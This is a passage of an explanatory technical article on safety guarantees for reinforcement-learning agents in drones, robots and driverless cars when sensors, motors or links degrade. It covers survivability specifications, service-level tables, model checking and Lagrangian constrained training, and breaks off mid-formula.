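# Safety guarantees for reinforcement-learning agents in autonomous systems under degraded service

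## What a learning agent is, and what degraded service does to it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, or agent, observes the state of a system, chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Engineers use the method in drones, road vehicles, robots and power systems, where a bad action can injure someone or wreck equipment. They therefore need a safety guarantee, which is an argument, based on stated assumptions, that quantities such as speed, voltage or distance to an obstacle will stay within set limits.

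Such a guarantee is hardest to give when the equipment only partly works. Sensors drift, motors wear, radio links drop and computers fall behind. Degraded service means that the system keeps operating in these conditions, but with fewer functions or lower performance.

### The learning loop

A drone that inspects a steel bridge might be controlled by a learning agent. Ten times a second, the drone's software reads its position and speed, the battery charge and the wind, which together make up the state. The agent then picks an action, such as a change of speed or direction. A moment later the drone is in a new state and the agent receives a reward, perhaps one point for each usable photograph of a girder. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to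 increase the total reward.

The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) defines an MDP by its set of states S, set of actions A, reward function r, transition probabilities P, distribution μ of starting states, and discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

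Safety depends mostly on the transition probabilities. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a drone on a grid of cells in a south-west wind. If the agent chooses "north", the drone moves one cell north with probability p, and the wind pushes it into the north-east cell with probability 1 − p. If there is a building in the north-east cell, a command that usually works sometimes causes a crash.

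### Rare harm, and the danger of training

An expected total is an average, so it can be high even if a policy occasionally leads to disaster. Suppose one policy keeps the bridge drone away from the girders and earns 100 points on every flight. Another flies closer and earns 110, but on one flight in 1,000 it hits a girder and scores −1,000. Its average is 0.999 × 110 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 108.9, so training would select the second policy. The crash penalty would have to exceed 9,890 points for the first policy to have the higher average, and a designer can only set that figure by knowing the crash rate in advance. Testing may not expose the problem either, because 100 trial flights have about a 90 percent chance of including no strikes. Over 1,000 flights in service, the chance of at least one strike is 63 percent.

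Task success has the same defect as a measure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey of robots and other physical AI systems, notes that a completion rate counts a job the same whether it was finished safely or through unsafe behaviour.

Training is also dangerous because the agent learns what an action does by trying it. Early in training it will try bad actions, and a single one near a bridge may destroy the system. A penalty teaches the agent to avoid an action only after the agent has incurred it. Könighofer and colleagues add that even a trained agent acting on its best knowledge is not guaranteed to always avoid unsafe actions.

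The usual remedy is to train in simulation, where crashes do no damage. But the agent must then work on a real machine, and Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) observe in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that transfer from simulators to real machines remains a research area in itself. Degraded service adds a further problem, because a simulator contains only the faults that somebody put into it.

### What can degrade, and which part of the model changes

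How a fault affects a guarantee depends on which part of the MDP it makes false. The table groups common faults by that part, using the bridge drone as the example.

| What degrades | What changes in the MDP | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Observations no longer match the state | A range finder sticks at five metres |
| Actuation | Transition probabilities change; some actions disappear | A worn motor weakens braking and climbing |
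| Communication | Observations go missing or arrive late; actions that need remote approval disappear | The link to the operator drops |
| Computing time | An action takes effect in a later state than the one it was chosen for | An overloaded processor delays commands |
| Surroundings | Transition probabilities change; new states or poor observations appear | Gusts, fog, or scaffolding missing from the map |

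A sensing fault leaves the physics unchanged, but the policy no longer receives the true state. If a drone's range finder sticks at five metres, the policy gets the same reading whether the drone is one metre or five metres from the girder, so it must treat both cases alike. Researchers model this as a partially observable MDP. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, gradual faults are particularly hard to catch because the readings stay plausible while the safety margin shrinks. A second sensor helps less if it shares a clock, a processor or a power supply with the first.

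Actuator faults change what the drone can do. At 6 metres per second, a drone that can brake at 3 metres per second squared stops in 6 metres. If a worn motor cuts its braking to 2 metres per second squared, it needs 9 metres. A drone flying at that speed towards a girder 7 metres away could stop in time without the fault, but not with it. The fault has shrunk the safe set, which is the set of states from which some choice of actions can keep meeting the safety requirement from then on. A low battery can also shrink the safe set, by putting the landing site out of reach.

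Delay uses up some of the same distance. If a command arrives 0.2 seconds late, this drone travels another 1.2 metres before it can respond, even if the command was good when the computer produced it. The average delay is therefore the wrong figure to check, because the danger comes from the rare long delays.

Designers can add a fault indicator to the state, so that the agent learns different behaviour for a healthy and a damaged drone. This works only as well as the fault detector does, and only for faults that occurred in training.

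Real events often involve more than one kind of degradation. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic signals. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requests confirmation before proceeding, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. A change in the surroundings had caused a delay in the control loop. The confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, but it depended on an environment assumption, which is a statement about the surroundings or hardware that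 must hold for the system to work as intended. Here, the assumption was that few cars would need an answer at the same moment.

### Three strengths of guarantee

"Safe" can mean a limit on expected cost, a limit on the probability of a violation, or no violation in any case the model contains. Brunke and colleagues arrange safety requirements on a similar scale. For the bridge drone, a violation is any moment spent within three metres of a girder.

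A limit on expected cost has the form E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{N−1}] ≤ d, where cₖ is the cost at step k, N is the number of steps and d is the limit. Suppose the cost is the time a drone spends inside the margin, and the limit is half a second per flight. The drone meets this limit if it spends half a second inside the margin on every flight, or if it spends 50 seconds there on one flight in 100 and not at all on the others. Because the cost is never negative, Markov's inequality caps the chance of spending 50 seconds or more inside the margin at 0.5/50, or 1 percent, but this gives little protection where one second there can destroy the drone.

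A limit on probability requires that Pr(no violation) ≥ p. An assessor has to ask what period this probability covers. Brunke and colleagues state the requirement for each time step, which can mislead. A flight of 17 minutes at ten decisions a second has roughly 10,000 steps. If each step is safe with probability 0.9999 and the steps are independent, the chance of a flight with no violations is only about 37 percent. For a mission, people usually want a figure that covers the whole run. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also give a form that does this, by limiting the probability that the accumulated cost exceeds a threshold.

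The strictest requirement allows no violation at any step, whatever the modelled surroundings do. A designer can meet it by treating wind and other traffic as an opponent and permitting an action only if the drone can remain safe against every later move of that opponent. A component that blocks all other actions is called a shield.

Methods that only discourage violations need no explicit model, because the agent learns about safety from experience. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that most research on safe reinforcement learning uses these methods. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard limits suit cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of voltage limits, but they require accurate models and tolerance for cautious behaviour. The same review recommends combining soft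 penalties during training with a hard filter on actions in operation.

Faults make the choice harder because sensors and actuators fail rarely, but the results can be catastrophic. Könighofer and colleagues say that a model without such failures is overly optimistic, while one in which sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. They instead give each failure a probability and limit the chance of harm over a finite period, such as the mission or battery life. This approach seems right for most degraded service, but engineers must justify the failure probabilities, and there is little data on rare faults, almost by definition.

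All three guarantees are statements about a model. Könighofer and colleagues stress that if the model omits something relevant to safety, a shield computed from it cannot prevent the resulting harm. The omission can be large and easy to miss. For instance, Brunke and colleagues assume throughout their review that the controller measures the state directly, possibly with noise, and they set aside the problem of estimating it. A proof that relies on this assumption may be sound and still not apply to a drone whose range finder is stuck.

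### Fail-safe, fail-operational and degrading systems

Reliability engineers have their own vocabulary for what a system does after a fault, and they use it loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found conflicting definitions across the automotive literature and proposed stricter ones. Each applies to a specific combination of faults:

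- A fail-operational system keeps delivering its function with at least its nominal performance.
- A fail-degraded system keeps delivering its function, with less than nominal performance.
- A fail-safe system ceases its function and moves to a well-defined condition.

In each case the system must remain in a safe state, which Stolte and colleagues define as one that poses no unreasonable risk. A system that cannot do so is fail-unsafe. Autonomous systems usually aim for graceful degradation, which is fail-degraded behaviour with a planned order of steps. For example, the bridge drone might slow down and keep a greater distance after losing one sensor, and land after losing two.

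The label depends on what counts as the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering with two motors. One motor develops a fault and stops exerting torque, so that motor is fail-safe. If the other can supply all the torque the steering needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply less, but still enough for safe driving, the steering is fail-degraded.

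A label for a whole system is a much bigger claim, because it has to hold for every combination of faults. Ten distinct faults can occur, alone or together, in 1,023 ways, and the common assumption that only one fault occurs at a time covers ten of them.

A response must also come in time to be safe. Tordeux, Julitz and colleagues (2024), in *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0*, explain that a system must detect a fault and reconfigure itself before the fault becomes hazardous. In their example of a braking system, the limit is 160 milliseconds, so even a reliable backup is no use if it takes over later than that.

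### Why stopping can be unsafe

Cutting the motion is often the right response to a fault in a stationary robot arm, but many designs do the same in machines for which it is wrong. A drone that stops its rotors falls. A two-legged robot needs active control to stay upright, and the ISO committee draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines that could become unstable without power. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds to these cases robots that carry a person or hold something hot or fragile. Such a robot may have to reach a stable support or set its load down before it can stop.

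Stopping can be dangerous in some places, even for a machine that can easily stand still. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan (Reuters, 2026). Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The doors opened, but GDN Online reported that some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, though *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

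Police spoke only of a "system failure". A later, unofficial commentary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the halt to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimum-risk" strategy of stopping on the spot. If that explanation is correct, the cars did what their designers had specified for a lost link, and the specification was at fault. Stolte and colleagues had warned that the "minimal risk condition" a vehicle reaches after a fault can still carry more than the acceptable risk.

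An engineer who needs a guarantee starts by defining the service levels, the safety thresholds each must keep, and what the machine should do when it cannot continue. The engineer then restricts the agent's actions, in both training and operation, and adds a trusted fallback and a safe way to switch between levels. Finally, the engineer must verify and test that the real system, including its faults, matches the model the guarantee is based on.

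## Specify the service levels and the thresholds each must keep

A service level is a defined set of functions and thresholds that a system must deliver under stated conditions. An engineer who specifies only full service cannot distinguish a tolerable loss of function from a dangerous one. *On the Definition of Survivability* (Knight and Sullivan, 2000) discusses this problem for the computer systems behind banking and telephone networks, and its definition of survivability is a good starting point for drones too.

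### What survivability adds to reliability and availability

*A Comparative Analysis of Network Dependability, Fault-tolerance, Reliability, Security, and Survivability* (Al-Kuwaiti, Kyriakopoulos and Hussein, 2009) defines the older terms. Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure from the start of a mission until time t. If the failure rate λ is constant, reliability equals e^(−λt), so a drone that fails on average once per 100 flight hours has a reliability of 0.997 over a 17-minute flight. Availability is the probability that the system works at a given instant.

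Neither figure describes what happens the rest of the time. Two drones can both be available for full service for 99 percent of their flying time even if, in the remaining 1 percent, one flies slowly and keeps well away from the bridge while the other tumbles.

Knight and Sullivan wanted a specification to state which degraded forms of service are acceptable, when each is most useful, and for what fraction of the time the system may use it. They called this survivability. Knight, Strunk and Sullivan (2003), in *Towards a Rigorous Definition of Information System Survivability*, made the same case for military as well as civilian systems. The formal definition, which Chen, Garg and Trivedi (2002) reproduce in *Network Survivability Performance Evaluation*, has four parts, {E, R, P, M}:

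- E describes the assumed operating environment, including its hazards and any changes that the designers can anticipate.
- R is a set of specifications, each a complete statement of a tolerable form of service. One of them is the preferred specification, which gives users the most value.
- P assigns a probability to every member of R, and the probabilities sum to one. The probability of the preferred specification is the fraction of operating time for which the system must meet it.
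- M is a finite-state machine {S, s₀, V, T}. S is a set of states, each with a member of R as its label, s₀ is the initial or preferred state, V is a set of customer values, and T is the matrix of transitions between states.

A system is survivable if it complies with its specification. For the bridge drone, E would include the wind limits and the known sensor faults. R might contain "inspect at full speed", "inspect slowly" and "land", and T would rule out switching from landing back to inspection in mid-air.

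Al-Kuwaiti and colleagues mention a six-part version of this specification. Knight and Strunk's version is a graph whose nodes are the acceptable service levels, each with a relative value to the users, and whose edges are the changes of level caused by conditions in the environment. The values help in choosing between two levels when the drone could safely operate at either, but they should never determine whether it keeps a safety threshold.

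Al-Kuwaiti and colleagues doubt that survivability is distinct from reliability. The standard definition of reliability refers to "required functions under stated conditions", which is broad enough to include degraded service. An engineer could write a reliability requirement for every degraded level, but together those requirements would amount to a survivability specification.

The probabilities in P sum to one, so the system must always be at some level in R, with no allowance for a drone that is out of control. No real machine can meet that requirement, so the engineer should add a failed state and limit its probability separately.

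P also fixes only the total time at each level. A drone that is degraded for 1 percent of its flying time may be degraded for 36 seconds in every hour, or for one spell of ten minutes in every 1,000. If the battery reserve lasts two minutes, the ten-minute spell could be fatal. Chen and colleagues similarly object that the definition covers how often abnormal conditions occur but not their impact. For the wireless network they studied, they added a calculation of the data packets lost during a failure. A drone specification needs safety thresholds at every level and a limit on how long the drone can stay there at a time.

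### Assured reconfiguration of an unmanned aircraft

Designers must also show that the system moves between service levels correctly. *Assured Reconfiguration* (Knight and Strunk, 2005) presents a way to prove this for aircraft software. Regulators allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a rate that Knight and Strunk consider essentially impossible to demonstrate with current approaches. Testing alone could not demonstrate it, because 95 percent confidence would require about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure.

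*Dependability through Assured Reconfiguration in Embedded System Software* (Strunk and Knight, 2006) argues that most functions do not need very high reliability, but must stop cleanly when they fail so that the aircraft can continue with simpler ones. The primary function can then have weaker dependability requirements than the system as a whole. This is attractive for a learning agent, which is among the hardest kinds of software to assure.

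Graceful degradation can also save hardware. Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst (2023), in *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems*, simulated a car's computers that shut down non-critical programs to make room for critical ones after a failure. With a balanced mix of programs, this cut redundancy overhead by 80 percent compared with backups that run all the time, but it made the non-critical programs less reliable.

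Knight and Strunk's example is an unmanned aircraft with four applications: sensors, flight control, autopilot and pilot interface. A change in the electrical power, the rudder or the autopilot can trigger a reconfiguration. With a working rudder, the configurations are these:

| Configuration | Power source | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Full service | Alternator | Normal |
| Altitude hold only | Alternator | Holds altitude, nothing else |
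| Flight control only | Alternator | Not working |
| Flight control only | Battery | Switched off |

Each row has a counterpart for a rudder stuck hard over to the left or right, in which the flight control system compensates, making eight configurations in total. These cover all 18 combinations of two power sources, three autopilot conditions and three rudder conditions, because on battery power the autopilot is off whatever its condition. The specification does not cover a loss of both power sources.

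Every reconfiguration must have these properties:

- It begins when an application generates a signal. It ends when all applications have finished initializing, or when a second signal arrives.
- The new configuration is appropriate for the circumstances.
- The change finishes within its time bound.
- The system invariant, a condition that must always be true, holds throughout the change.
- The sequence of signals obeys an additional restriction. Without one, a stream of signals might keep restarting the change and prevent the aircraft from settling in any configuration.

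Suppose the rudder sticks to the left during full service. The software handles this in four frames, which are fixed slices of computing time. In the first frame, the sensor application signals the fault while the other applications run normally. In the second, all applications reach a state from which they can reconfigure. In the third, the flight control system prepares to compensate for the rudder, and in the fourth, everything runs normally in the new configuration. If each frame took 50 milliseconds, the whole change would take 200 milliseconds.

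Knight and Strunk proved the properties in PVS, a theorem-proving system that checks every step of a proof mechanically. They first proved that any system that fits a general specification has the properties. For a particular aircraft, an engineer then specifies its configurations, environment and transitions, and PVS generates the conditions, called proof obligations, that these must satisfy to fit the general specification. PVS generated 75 proof obligations for the example aircraft. Most came from the way PVS works, most of the others were trivial, and Knight and Strunk proved them all. They expect larger systems could need harder proofs.

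The proof covers the order and timing of software configurations, not aerodynamics, so it does not establish that an aircraft with a jammed rudder can fly straight. It assumes that computers and applications are fail-stop, meaning they halt instead of producing wrong outputs, and that the data bus connecting them is extremely dependable. Strunk, Knight and Aiello (2005) extended the proofs to several programs running at once but kept the fail-stop model.

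A neural network that receives a false reading still outputs an action that looks like any other. A learning agent therefore needs a separate component to detect the fault and generate the signal that starts the reconfiguration.

The lowest service level needs as careful a specification as the others. In a runway-monitoring example by Strunk and Knight, which Foo summarizes in *Assured Reconfiguration of Embedded Real-Time Software*, the software can monitor the runway and its surroundings, or the runway alone. The specification also includes two responses for when it can do neither. The software either halts and alerts the pilots, or commands the aircraft to climb and alerts them.

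### Checking the levels with Petri nets and Markov chains

*Investigating System Survivability from a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2014) observes that the original definition lacks a model of the system's behaviour and a method to verify compliance, and supplies a probabilistic version of both. Other researchers have translated specifications into forms that can be handled by existing model checkers, which are programs that search every state a model can reach.

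*A model-driven approach to survivability requirements assessment for critical systems* (Bernardi, Dranca and Merseguer, 2015) specifies service levels and thresholds for a military command system. In full-functionality mode, the service for sending reports must be available 99 percent of the time and respond within 10 seconds. Under radio jamming, a degraded-performance mode relaxes these thresholds to 95 percent and 100 seconds. After eavesdropping, a degraded-confidentiality mode keeps the original response time but restricts which information officers can exchange.

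Their tool turns the modes into a Petri net, a diagram of places and transitions in which tokens mark the current condition. Each mode becomes a place, and each threat or countermeasure becomes a transition that moves a token from one place to another. The model checker then tests three properties:

- AG(EF(init)): from every reachable state, some path leads back to full functionality.
- EF(pre_s): some path leads to a state in which countermeasure s can start.
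- G(pre_c ⇒ F pre_s): whenever threat c can occur, the system later reaches a state in which countermeasure s can start.

The first check failed because the system could not leave degraded confidentiality, so the engineer added shielded equipment, which the specification assumed would always prevent eavesdropping. A second check showed that the system could not recover from degraded performance, so the engineer added a step to restore the original radio link once the jamming ended. A later check showed that a procedure for monitoring damaged communication nodes could never start. The specification assumed that redundancy would cover every loss of a node, so the procedure had nothing to detect. The engineer changed the specification to allow redundancy to fail.

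These are real design errors, and finding them before anybody builds the system takes little effort. But the repair for eavesdropping shows that a specification can pass for a poor reason, because the shielding made the check succeed by removing the only way into the degraded mode from the model. That real shielding works this well is an assumption about the environment, which the model checker cannot test.

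The method has two other limits that matter for a drone. It assumes that only one threat occurs at a time and that a degraded mode does not degrade further. Bernardi and colleagues estimate that considering all combinations of threats would make the work of generating the model proportional to n factorial instead of n, where n is the number of threats. The checks also cover only the order of events, so they do not establish that a mode achieves its 99 percent availability.

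The recovery property also needs changing, since a drone with a worn motor should not have to return to full service. AG(EF(full service or landed)) is a better requirement, but it only guarantees that a path to the ground exists. A drone could satisfy it by circling until its battery ran out, so the engineer also needs a time limit.

Markov chains can express time limits and probabilities. Chen and colleagues turn the state machine M into a continuous-time Markov chain by giving each transition a rate, then calculate the long-run probability of each state. Cloth's *Model Checking Survivability* expresses survivability as a formula in CSL, a logic for stating probabilities and deadlines over such a chain, and a model checker tests the formula automatically.

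Suppose reflections blind one of the bridge drone's range finders twice per flight hour, for 36 seconds on average, and the drone inspects slowly until the reading returns. The drone enters slow inspection at a rate of 2 per hour and leaves it at a rate of 100 per hour, so it spends 100/102, or 98 percent, of its time at full service. That may satisfy the customer, but suppose the specification also includes the CSL requirement P≥0.99[F≤120 full service], meaning that after each interruption the drone must return to full service within 120 seconds with a probability of at least 99 percent. The actual probability is 1 − e^(−100 × 120/3,600), or 96.4 percent, so the drone fails the requirement. About one interruption in 28 lasts more than 120 seconds, or one every 14 flight hours.

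Cloth describes two ways to build the model. If it includes random failures and repairs, an engineer can set long-run requirements such as the 98 percent. If it starts after a failure has already happened, the engineer can check only the recovery but needs no failure rate, which often makes this model easier to defend for rare faults.

For the rates, Chen and colleagues also assume that failures are independent and that the time to each failure follows an exponential distribution, in which a component is no more likely to fail as it ages. Fog that blinds several sensors at once violates the first assumption, and a motor that wears out violates the second.

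### Graceful degradation in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use "graceful degradation" in a different sense. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) defines it in words as optimizing the drop in a model's performance as its data move further from its training distribution. In symbols, if A(d) is the model's accuracy on data at distance d from its training data, the aim is to keep the loss A(0) − A(d) small as d grows.

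This definition describes how steeply performance falls but sets no minimum. Suppose a drone has to recognize at least 90 percent of obstacles. A vision model whose accuracy falls from 95 to 80 percent in fog degrades more gracefully than one that falls to 40 percent, but both breach the threshold. The definition also doesn't list acceptable service levels or give a rule for moving between them. An engineer cannot use it in place of a survivability specification, though some of the techniques that Dymond surveys can help to meet one.

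Dymond divides these techniques into active approaches and passive ones, which leave the model unchanged. With a passive approach, a disaster-response drone might report uncertainty and ask a person to examine the area, or it might recognize that land is flooded without identifying what lies underneath. The uncertainty report could serve as the entry condition for a lower service level, and a coarse label such as "obstacle" may be enough for that level.

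Models are often confidently wrong about unfamiliar data, so the report may not come when the drone needs it. A second signal, such as a visibility sensor, is a sensible precaution. Active approaches retrain the model on the new data, which may restore performance but also changes a verified component. The engineer would have to verify the model again before relying on it in flight.

### A table of levels for the inspection drone

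The following table applies these ideas to the bridge drone, which has two laser range finders and a camera. All the numbers are illustrative. At every service level, the drone must stay at least three metres from the girders.

| | Level 1: full inspection | Level 2: slow inspection | Level 3: landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | All checks pass | One range finder fails its check, or a test stop measures braking of 2 to 3 m/s² | Both range finders fail, braking is below 2 m/s², under 3 minutes of battery energy remain, or time at level 1 or 2 runs out |
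| Functions kept | Agent chooses route, speed and photographs | Agent takes photographs from further away | Flight to the landing site and descent |
| Speed | At most 3 m/s | At most 1 m/s | At most 1 m/s |
| Measured distance to girders | At least 7 m | At least 8 m, within 10 seconds of entry | At least 8 m, within 10 seconds of entry |
| Distance to landing site | At most 50 m across and 50 m up | At most 50 m across and 50 m up | Decreasing to zero |
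| Maximum time | 14 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Permitted next levels | 2 or 3 | 1 if all checks pass again, otherwise 3 | None until staff have inspected the drone |

The faults determine the distances. At level 1 the drone makes a test stop every minute, and the table is based on the assumption that braking falls by no more than 1 m/s² between tests. The drone may so have to brake at only 2 m/s² before a test reveals a worn motor. Detecting a fault, switching level and passing on the command together take up to half a second. At 3 m/s the drone covers 1.5 metres in that time and another 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 metres while braking. Adding the three-metre margin and 0.25 metres of sensor error gives seven metres.

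At level 2 the drone flies more slowly, but its sensor readings are less trustworthy. With one range finder gone, only the camera can check the remaining one, and in this example the camera misses errors of up to 3.5 metres. Braking may fall to 1 m/s² between tests. The sum is now 0.5 + 0.5 + 3 + 3.5 = 7.5 metres, rounded up to eight in the table.

A drone that was seven metres away when the fault occurred cannot be eight metres away an instant later, so the table allows it ten seconds to back off. The three-metre limit has no such allowance. It serves as Knight and Strunk's invariant, which must hold before, during and after the change. In general, a switch is safe only if the drone is in the safe set of the level it enters.

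The time limits come from the battery and the risk of a second fault. Flying 50 metres across and then 50 metres down at 1 m/s takes 100 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds to stop and back away. If the remaining range finder at level 2 fails once per 1,000 hours, the chance of it failing during a two-minute stay is about 1 in 30,000, compared with 1 in 6,000 for a ten-minute stay. *Stochastic model checking for predicting component failures and service availability* (Calder and Sevegnani, 2016) addresses the same kind of question for a communications service by modelling how the likelihood of failure depends on whether a repair takes one hour, two hours or more.

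### A level that no detectable condition triggers

The entry condition for level 2 must be something the software can observe. A worn motor is the right reason to slow down, but the software cannot observe the wear, and in steady flight the motor may still produce enough thrust to hide it. If the condition were "a motor is worn", the drone would then stay at level 1 until it had to brake hard near a girder, when discovering the problem is most dangerous.

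A model checker may not catch this. The test EF(pre_s) finds countermeasures that no path in the model reaches, such as the node-monitoring procedure in the military system. But if the model contains an event called "motor worn" that leads to level 2, the level is reachable and the test passes, even though the software on the real drone lacks that information.

The engineer can prevent the error by writing every entry condition as a measurement, with a threshold and a maximum detection time. That is why the table specifies a test stop. The test runs only once a minute, so the level 1 distance has to allow for wear that the drone has not yet detected. Continuous monitoring of motor current and rotor speed might justify a shorter distance, if trials showed that these readings reliably reveal weak braking.

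### A fault combination that no level covers

The table still contains an error. No entry condition mentions the camera, so three of the eight combinations of working and failed sensors (two range finders and the camera) have no valid level. The four combinations with a working camera are covered. If only the camera fails, the drone stays at level 1, where it is safe but takes no photographs. If the camera and either range finder fail, the table puts the drone at level 2, although nothing can now check the remaining range finder and the eight-metre calculation no longer holds. If all three sensors fail, the drone tries to land with no measurement of its distance from the bridge.

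Adding camera failure to the entry conditions for level 3 solves part of the problem, because the drone then begins to land while its range finders still work. It does not help in sudden fog, which can scatter the laser beams and blind the camera at once. Multiplying the three failure rates as if they were independent would make this event look almost impossible. The engineer could add a fourth level, such as a vertical descent using only the barometer and gyroscopes, and restrict flights to places with clear ground below. Alternatively, the engineer could state an environment assumption about visibility and ground the drone when the forecast does not support it.

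Listing combinations by hand soon becomes impractical. In *Timing Assurance of Avionic Reconfiguration Schemes using Formal Analysis*, da Fontoura, do Nascimento and colleagues work out the feasible configurations of an avionics system before flight and check their timing with a model checker. In *A Formal Model and Analysis of Feature Degradation in Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Becker and Voss (2016) calculate which functions a vehicle can keep after its computers or programs fail. Weiss and colleagues note that one exhaustive method needs a solution for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n control units and has to recalculate them all whenever somebody adds an application.

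Grouping faults by their effect reduces the work. The unmanned aircraft's specification does this by switching off the autopilot on battery power. Many designers also send every unlisted combination of faults to the lowest level, which is reasonable only if that level can keep its thresholds with whatever equipment is left. The drone's landing level does not meet this condition because it needs at least one working distance sensor. If a combination of faults disables all of these sensors in flight, the drone can only weaken its requirements and try to keep the most important ones.

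## Train the agent under a limit on expected cost

Once the service levels and thresholds are set, the agent has to learn to meet them. A fixed crash penalty is hard to choose in advance, so a constrained MDP replaces it with a limit on average cost. The designer sets this limit, and the training algorithm searches for the penalty that keeps the agent within it.

### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ and a limit dᵢ on each. A cost function scores every step, as the reward does. The bridge drone might incur a cost of 1 each time it comes within three metres of a girder, and a second cost for the energy it uses. If J(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, and J_Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost i, the problem is:

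maximize J(π) subject to J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that linear programming can find the best policy for a finite model with known transition probabilities. A drone with continuous positions and a neural-network policy needs an approximate search instead.

Most papers discount costs as they do rewards, which can hide late violations. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a violation one minute into a flight counts only 0.24 percent as much as one at take-off. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) defines the limit on discounted cost but measures the undiscounted cost of each episode (one complete run of the task). An assessor should ask for the undiscounted cost.

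### One round of training

Reinforcement-learning algorithms maximize a single number, so the limit has to become part of that number. The Lagrangian does this with a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The problem can be treated as a game in which an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy keeps the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which makes L equal to the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that keep the limit.

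In practice, algorithms reverse the order and look for the λ that minimizes the maximum of L over policies. For a fixed λ, finding that maximum is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the reversal does not change the answer in theory. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

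A round of training has three steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the software records the average cost.
2. The software updates the policy. For each action it estimates a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c, which measure how much more reward and cost the action brings than the policy's average in that state. Actions with a high value of (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ) become more likely.
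3. The software updates the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.

The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page for SafePO, a library of safe-learning algorithms, gives typical numbers. The limit is 25, the measured cost is 50, λ starts at 0.001 and η is 0.035. Under the rule above, λ rises to 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876. For an action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1, the combined advantage falls from 2.0 to 0.60, so training still encourages the action. If the cost stays at 50, the combined advantage turns negative only after two more updates, when λ reaches 2.626.

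### Why costs overshoot

The same delay also makes the agent too cautious. The multiplier adds up past excesses, so it rises while the cost is above the limit and peaks just as the cost comes down to 25. The large multiplier then drives the cost far below the limit. As the multiplier falls, risky actions become worthwhile again, and the cost climbs back over the limit.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel recognized this pattern from control engineering, where a controller that reacts only to accumulated error tends to oscillate. They also note that proofs of convergence rely on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so training may produce many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. They add a term proportional to the current excess and another that responds when the cost is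 rising. On the easiest level of their benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues found that this PID method exceeded the limit by less than the plain method on every task where either exceeded it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a newer controller that has also reduced oscillation, but so far only in simulation.

### Constrained policy optimization

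Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay within the cost limit. Their 2017 method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), estimates a new policy's reward and cost from data that the old policy gathered. These estimates are accurate only for similar policies, so CPO lets each update change the policy only slightly. It keeps the KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, below a bound δ on average over states. Among the policies in this "trust region" whose estimated cost is within the limit, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

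If the update solves this problem exactly, the cost of the new policy satisfies

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

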